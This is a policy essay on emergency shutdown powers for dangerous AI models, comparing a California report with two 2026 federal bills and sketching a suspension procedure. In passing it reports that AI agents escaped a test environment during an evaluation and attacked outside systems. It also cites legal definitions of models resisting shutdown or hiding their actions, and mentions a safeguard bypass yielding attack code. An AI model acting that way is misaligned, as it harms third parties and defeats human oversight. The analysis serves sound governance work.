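In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside computer systems, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger safeguards. Two years earlier he had vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to build an emergency shutdown, or "kill switch". The agencies' report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that state officials have the power to order an emergency shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists four outside experts who advised on the report.

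UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, based on a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu, describes the shutdown power in the most detail. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. An order would take effect immediately, though the developer could ask a court to block it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the danger has passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

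Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain its system. If refusal is a legal condition, officials must ask the company first, which may take a few hours but would prevent some needless orders. The recommendations have no legal force, and legislators can propose bills from 7 December.

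The Cato Institute commentary covers governors' general emergency powers, which state legislatures mostly wrote for floods, fires and enemy attacks. It recommends basing an emergency declaration on findings by a technical body independent of the company involved, and barring governors from using an AI incident to seize property or suspend unrelated laws.

Members of Congress introduced two bills on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a frontier model. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by the Democrat Ted Lieu, would give the secretary of homeland security similar powers. According to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), the House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees the same day.

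| Proposal | Trigger | Duration | Cost assessment | Reviewer | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California report | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Until the danger passes | None described, but least restrictive measure | Courts, then the state emergency office | Order continues |
| Cato Institute | Independent, verifiable findings | About 14 days, then a fixed term | None | State legislature | Order lapses |
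| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None | Commerce secretary, then a federal court | Order lapses |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | No limit | None, but action must be proportionate | Homeland security secretary, then a federal court | Order continues |

None of the four would require officials to estimate what an order costs. Requiring a measure to be proportionate or least restrictive helps somewhat, because officials have to compare options. But they could do that by ranking the options from mild to severe, without finding out, for example, how many hospitals use the model.

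### Would the bills have covered the alarms of 2026?

The June alarm over Fable 5 probably would not have triggered the AI Kill Switch Act. The Act covers incidents in which a model resists shutdown, hides what it is doing, pursues a goal nobody gave it, or causes unintended harm that kills at least ten people or costs at least $100 million. Amazon's researchers had instead found a way for people to misuse a model that was doing what its user asked.

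The bill's definition excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could exclude the July attack on Hugging Face, which seems to be the kind of event the bill is for, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a cybersecurity evaluation. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the agents had left theirs. A court might accept this, but Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only conduct that stays inside the test.

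The FRONTIER Act could have covered both events if officials had found a large enough danger. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by helping with certain weapons, acting without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

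Under the bill, a model's help with weapons, including cyber weapons, can justify an order only if that help is not "publicly available". In June Anthropic argued that eight other models could do what Fable 5 had done, which might have prevented an order under this wording. But a separate exception for public information applies only when the information comes from a source "other than a foundation model", which suggests that help from rival models doesn't count as publicly available. The bill therefore leaves unclear whether a review should consider what rival models can do, even though this can determine whether a suspension has any benefit.

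### The FRONTIER Act's timetable

The commerce secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without a technical assessment. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The order lasts at most 45 days.

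To continue the measure, the secretary must issue a final order with a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and the facts behind it. If the department has published relevant test methods, it must apply them first. A final order lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on current facts.

The June suspension lasted 18 days, so under this timetable it could have ended before the secretary had to make a full finding. The bill requires publication only of final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order. The public would therefore have learned why the government lifted the June restriction but might never have seen the original order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one was issued, except on constitutional grounds.

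The bill would still improve on the procedure officials used in June. Congressional committees would receive the order and its preliminary basis within three days. The order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. The department would bear the burden of proof at the hearing.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the emergency section as the only way any federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds. A president could no longer use an export letter for that purpose, though officials might claim that the letter had a different purpose.

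The bill's regular reviews are weaker. The Commerce Department must review its rules for developers' safety frameworks every year and the bill's coverage thresholds every two years. But the department can only raise the thresholds, so it could not extend the law to models trained with less computing power, even if clear evidence showed they were dangerous.

The bill could also weaken reviews in the states. One clause would block state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. The clause doesn't list emergency shutdowns, so California might keep a power to stop a model but lose the audits and incident reports that would help officials decide when to use it.

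### Planned adaptive regulation

In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen found few American health, safety and environmental programmes in which regulators had both committed to revisiting a rule and arranged to gather new evidence for the review. Many laws set a review date without arranging for new evidence, so reviewers have to work with whatever data exists, as happened in the American study of gain-of-function research.

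The US limits on very fine particles in the air are a good example of planned adaptation. The Environmental Protection Agency set the first ones in 1997. Industry disputed the health studies behind them, partly because outsiders couldn't see the data. The law already required a review every five years, and Congress paid for research to inform the next one. The Health Effects Institute, which the agency and carmakers jointly fund, obtained the disputed data, repeated the analysis and broadly confirmed the findings in 2000. The agency tightened the daily limit in 2006, about four years late, but with much better evidence than it had in 1997.

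In *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener divide planned adaptation into two kinds. In the discretionary kind, officials study new evidence and decide what to change. In the automatic kind, the rule states how it will change when a measurement crosses a set threshold.

American stock exchanges have an automatic rule of this sort. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, trading normally stops for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020. Nobody had to decide whether each fall was serious enough, so there was nobody to lobby to keep the market open.

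That works because a computer can measure a share index exactly. Nobody can measure the danger of a bypass that precisely. A fully automatic rule could shut down a hospital's software because of a faulty test. An AI suspension can expire automatically, but a decision to impose or tighten a restriction needs someone's judgment.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment states in advance what someone will do if a particular danger appears. Holden Karnofsky described the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), before he joined Anthropic. His main example was a model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model would have to ensure that users can't easily get that help, and delay the model's release or further development if it can't do so in time.

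The approach lets people who disagree about the future agree on a rule. Someone who thinks no model will gain the ability for ten years can accept the commitment because it should impose little burden until then. The approach also directs testing towards evidence that would change a decision.

A company can drop a voluntary commitment of this kind, as Anthropic did in February 2026 with its pledge to pause. A law is harder to drop, but legislators may define the triggering condition so vaguely that officials can always claim it has been met or always deny it. Companies' commitments also usually state when they will add safeguards, but not when they will remove them. An urgent order needs to state both, because people who rely on a suspended model need to know what would end the suspension.

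### A worked procedure: the first day

These ideas could work together in the invented case from the start, where a flawed model is worth $100 million a month to its users. An official has a few hours to decide, and the law requires a one-page statement with the order.

| Item | Entry in the statement |
|---|---|
| Danger | Users can get past the safeguards and obtain working attack code |
| Chance of an attack this month | 5 to 40 percent |
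| Harm from an attack | $300 million to $1 billion |
| Cost of a month's suspension | $60 million to $150 million |
| Alternatives | Verified users only, ready in five days; filter, ready in ten |
| Main uncertainty | Whether rival models have the same flaw |
| Decision | Suspend now, admit verified users from day 5, order ends on day 21 |

If suspension would remove the whole danger, the break-even probability ranges from 6 percent (lowest cost, highest harm) to 50 percent (highest cost, lowest harm). Estimates of the chance of an attack fall on both sides of the middle of that range, so the official can't show whether a suspension is worthwhile. A five-day suspension is reasonable because the better option isn't ready, but a month-long one would be much harder to defend on the same evidence.

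If there is a 10 percent chance of attack, spread evenly over the month, each day of suspension instead of verified access has a net cost of about $2.3 million. Letting verified users back on day 5 instead of day 14 therefore saves about $20 million.

An official in a hurry will get some of these numbers wrong, but the statement still helps because a reviewer can later compare each number with what happened. It should record who supplied each estimate so that officials learn, over several alarms, whose figures to trust.

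### Collecting data from day one

The order should require the developer to keep its usage records from the weeks before the suspension. The AI Kill Switch Act similarly requires a developer under an order to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of how the model runs. In the June case, records of who had used Fable 5 before the shutdown may have expired within a month.

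Officials also need data on the harm the order causes. They can ask a sample of hospitals each week about delayed diagnoses, and ask software teams how many security flaws they have left unrepaired. The AI Kill Switch Act requires developers to tell users about an order and how it may affect them. That notice could include a link for reporting losses.

Officials can measure the rule's costs properly as verified users regain access to the model. They can't check every organisation at once, so some will wait longer than others. If officials draw lots for places in the queue, they can compare the organisations still waiting with those that have access again. Suppose 200 software firms apply, and 100 drawn at random regain access a week before the rest. If the first group repairs an average of 12 flaws per firm that week and the second group nine, the model probably helped each firm repair about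 three more flaws a week on average. The lottery adds almost no delay because the firms would have had to wait anyway. Emergency hospitals should go first without a lottery, even though researchers then learn less about them.

### Independent findings by day 14

Testers who work for neither the developer nor the official who signed the order should report by day 14 on whether the bypass works, how far attackers could extend it and what rival models can do.

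The testers should report how many times they tried to extend the bypass. If all 30 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 10 percent. If all 300 fail, it is probably below 1 percent. Both figures come from what statisticians call the rule of three. When every attempt fails, three divided by the number of attempts gives an upper limit on the success rate with 95 percent confidence. The limit applies only to attempts like the ones the testers made, so a cleverer attacker could still succeed.

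The order should not continue by default if no report arrives. The law could allow one extra week for late findings and then end the order unless the official renews it on other evidence.

### Renewing, lifting and tightening the order

Renewal should require evidence gathered since the last decision, though that evidence may show that the facts haven't changed. If testers repeat the experiment and the bypass still works, the danger remains and the official may renew. The FRONTIER Act rightly requires a finding based on the facts at the time of renewal.

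The official should write the main conditions for changing the order into it on the first day.

| If | Then |
|---|---|
| The repaired filter stops 99 percent of attempts in independent tests, and testers can't extend the bypass | Restore access for everyone within two days |
| Several models that anyone can download do the same tasks equally well | Restore access, because the order removes little danger |
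| The bypass unlocks more dangerous abilities | Keep the public out and test rival models |
| Someone uses the bypass in a real attack | Suspend verified users too until investigators know how the attacker got access |

The first condition should cover account blocking as well as the filter, because the chance of a single attempt passing the filter can easily mislead. If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of passing, someone who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. If the developer blocks an account after five attempts, the chance falls to about 5 percent per account.

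A developer may also train its filter to pass the official test without making the model much safer. Officials can reduce this problem by publishing the standard but keeping the test questions secret.

No list will cover every situation, so the official should be free to depart from it, but should have to publish an explanation within a few days.

### Before anything becomes permanent

A series of short renewals can turn into a permanent rule that nobody has assessed. The FRONTIER Act sets no limit on the number of renewals, so a secretary could keep a model off the market for years, 90 days at a time, without estimating the cost.

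In the invented case, the order and its renewals should end after six months in total unless the legislature extends them. If officials want a lasting rule, such as verified access for every model with similar hacking abilities, they should use those months to do a full cost-benefit analysis and take public comments. They would have data from the lottery and the weekly surveys, which a normal assessment, done before a rule takes effect, could not have.

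The legislature could still deadlock while the danger is real, but it would have six months to act, rather than the 14 days the Cato Institute suggests. The official can also narrow the restriction well before the six months end.

Within a month of the order's end, the reviewers should publish what it cost, which estimates proved wrong and whether a narrower measure would have worked. Attack code and intelligence sources should go in a classified annex. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires its notices to Congress to be unclassified as far as practicable but allows a classified annex.

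### Secret evidence

The government may have good evidence that it can't publish, such as an intercepted message from a foreign hacking group. The public part of the report could then look weak even though the decision was sound, or officials could defend a weak decision by pointing to the unpublished annex.

For decades, Britain has had an independent reviewer of its terrorism laws, usually a senior lawyer, who is cleared to read secret material and writes reports that ministers must lay before Parliament. A reviewer of AI orders could do the same and state publicly whether the secret evidence supports the decision. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found little benefit from the bulk collection of phone records, which showed that cleared outsiders can reach an unwelcome conclusion.

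The developer also has a claim to see the evidence. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must give the developer all the information behind the order, with no stated exception for classified material. A secretary might leave the best evidence out of the decision to avoid disclosing it. Showing the material only to a few cleared employees or lawyers would be safer, but they might not be able to discuss it with the engineers who could respond to it.

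### A developer who controls the data

Most of the records a reviewer needs belong to the company under investigation, which may interpret its duties narrowly or stay silent. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* gives two examples from 2026. OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks legal uncertainty may partly explain this.

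Of the two American bills, only the AI Kill Switch Act would let officials demand documents and testimony, inspect sites and check that a company has complied. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute commentary, broadly welcomes the FRONTIER Act but objects to its lack of investigative powers, comparing its reporting system to an aviation regulator that collects reports but can't send anyone to examine a crash.

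Reviewers can also get evidence from cloud companies, which know how much computing power a model used, from customers, who have their own logs, and from victims, who know what an attacker did. After the July attack, Hugging Face published its account before OpenAI did. The law could treat missing developer records as a reason to keep a restriction, so that developers gain nothing by deleting them.

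### A reviewer without staff

A 14-day deadline is useless if no testers are available. The Canary Institute commentary notes that the FRONTIER Act appropriates no money. Auditors under the Act must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, but only the largest developers, roughly five companies, have to hire an auditor. For any other developer, nobody has a duty to pass on a warning.

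California must publish its criteria for independent verifiers by May 2027 and complete key work on a register of auditors by December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. If legislators create the shutdown power before then, the first orders may come before anyone is qualified to check them.

Reviewers can also depend too much on the companies. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI developers. The California recommendations suggest that the state could assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them. The recommendations also propose a surcharge on auditors' fees, but it would fund a public computing programme, not emergency reviews.

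Permanent legal status may matter as much as money. The US government set up a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to investigate major computer attacks. The board had no statute of its own, and a departmental memo dissolved it in January 2025 in the middle of an investigation.

In the invented case, a $5 million review pays for itself if it replaces a suspension with verified access just over two days sooner, even though a standing team looks expensive in a year without alarms.

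### Pressure to lift too early, or too late

A developer with a suspended model has a strong reason to lobby, and a government may want to trade the restriction for something else, as happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. Written conditions help because outsiders can see whether the developer met them. The FRONTIER Act would require a published decision, with reasons, whenever the secretary lifts an order. The Act would not stop a secretary from accepting a weak fix, since the secretary both writes the conditions and decides whether the developer has met them.

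Officials may also keep an order in force too long because they fear being blamed for an attack the day after they lift it. The AI Kill Switch Act does little about this. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and if the secretary does not answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The order has no end date, so an official can keep it in force by doing nothing. Treating silence as a refusal makes sense during the first week of an emergency, but the order also needs an expiry date.

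Auditors have mixed incentives too. The FRONTIER Act protects a licensed auditor from most lawsuits if a model it assessed contributes to a catastrophe. That clause does not mention losses from a false alarm, so an auditor might worry more about being sued for raising an alarm than for missing a danger. But it could also lose its licence for missing a danger, which gives it a reason to raise the alarm.

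### Released weights

The procedure assumes that a suspension can stop people from using a model, but once a developer has released the model's weights, anyone with a copy can keep running it. Suppose 10,000 people have downloaded the weights and 99 percent obey an order to delete them. The remaining 100 copies are enough for an attack, and the people who kept them are probably the ones officials most wanted to stop.

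An order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of a suspended model and later models trained substantially on its outputs. It could bind an American company that knows about the order and works with the developer, but it couldn't do much about an anonymous user abroad.

Testing therefore has to come before release. Officials could use the same one-page statement, test deadline and expiry date for a short hold on a release. If the model's weights are already public, they should estimate that an order can prevent only a very small share of the harm, and focus on warning likely targets and repairing the flaws the model can exploit.

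### Who pays for a mistaken order?

In March 1989 an anonymous caller told the US embassy in Chile that someone had poisoned fruit with cyanide. American inspectors found traces of it in two grapes, and the US government blocked imports of Chilean fruit for several days. Growers and importers sued for more than $200 million, arguing that the laboratory work was careless. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected their claims because the law protects the government from lawsuits over officials' policy judgments. Users who sued the government for suspending an AI model would probably face the same obstacle.

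Neither the FRONTIER Act's emergency section nor the AI Kill Switch Act provides compensation. The developer and its customers would bear the losses from an order, and the official who issued it would have no financial reason to end it.

When the US government orders poultry farmers to destroy a flock because of bird flu, it pays them for the birds that are still alive. It pays nothing for birds that have already died, so farmers have a reason to report an outbreak early. A similar scheme for AI could pay only developers that reported a flaw promptly and had the required safeguards. That would give companies less reason to keep quiet about flaws.

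Paying for every loss would be expensive and would invite inflated claims. A government could let users bear the cost of a short, reasonable precaution and pay only for losses after independent findings show that the order is unnecessary. In the invented case, a full suspension costs users about $3.3 million a day. If the issuing department had to pay half of that from its own budget, each day of delay after those findings would cost it about $1.7 million.

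Compensating only for mistaken suspensions would give officials a new reason to leave dangerous models running. People harmed after officials mistakenly decide not to act would usually be unable to sue the government. Congress created a fund for victims of the September 11 attacks less than two weeks after they happened. A standing fund for AI attacks, financed by a levy on frontier developers, would compensate victims when officials restrict too little.
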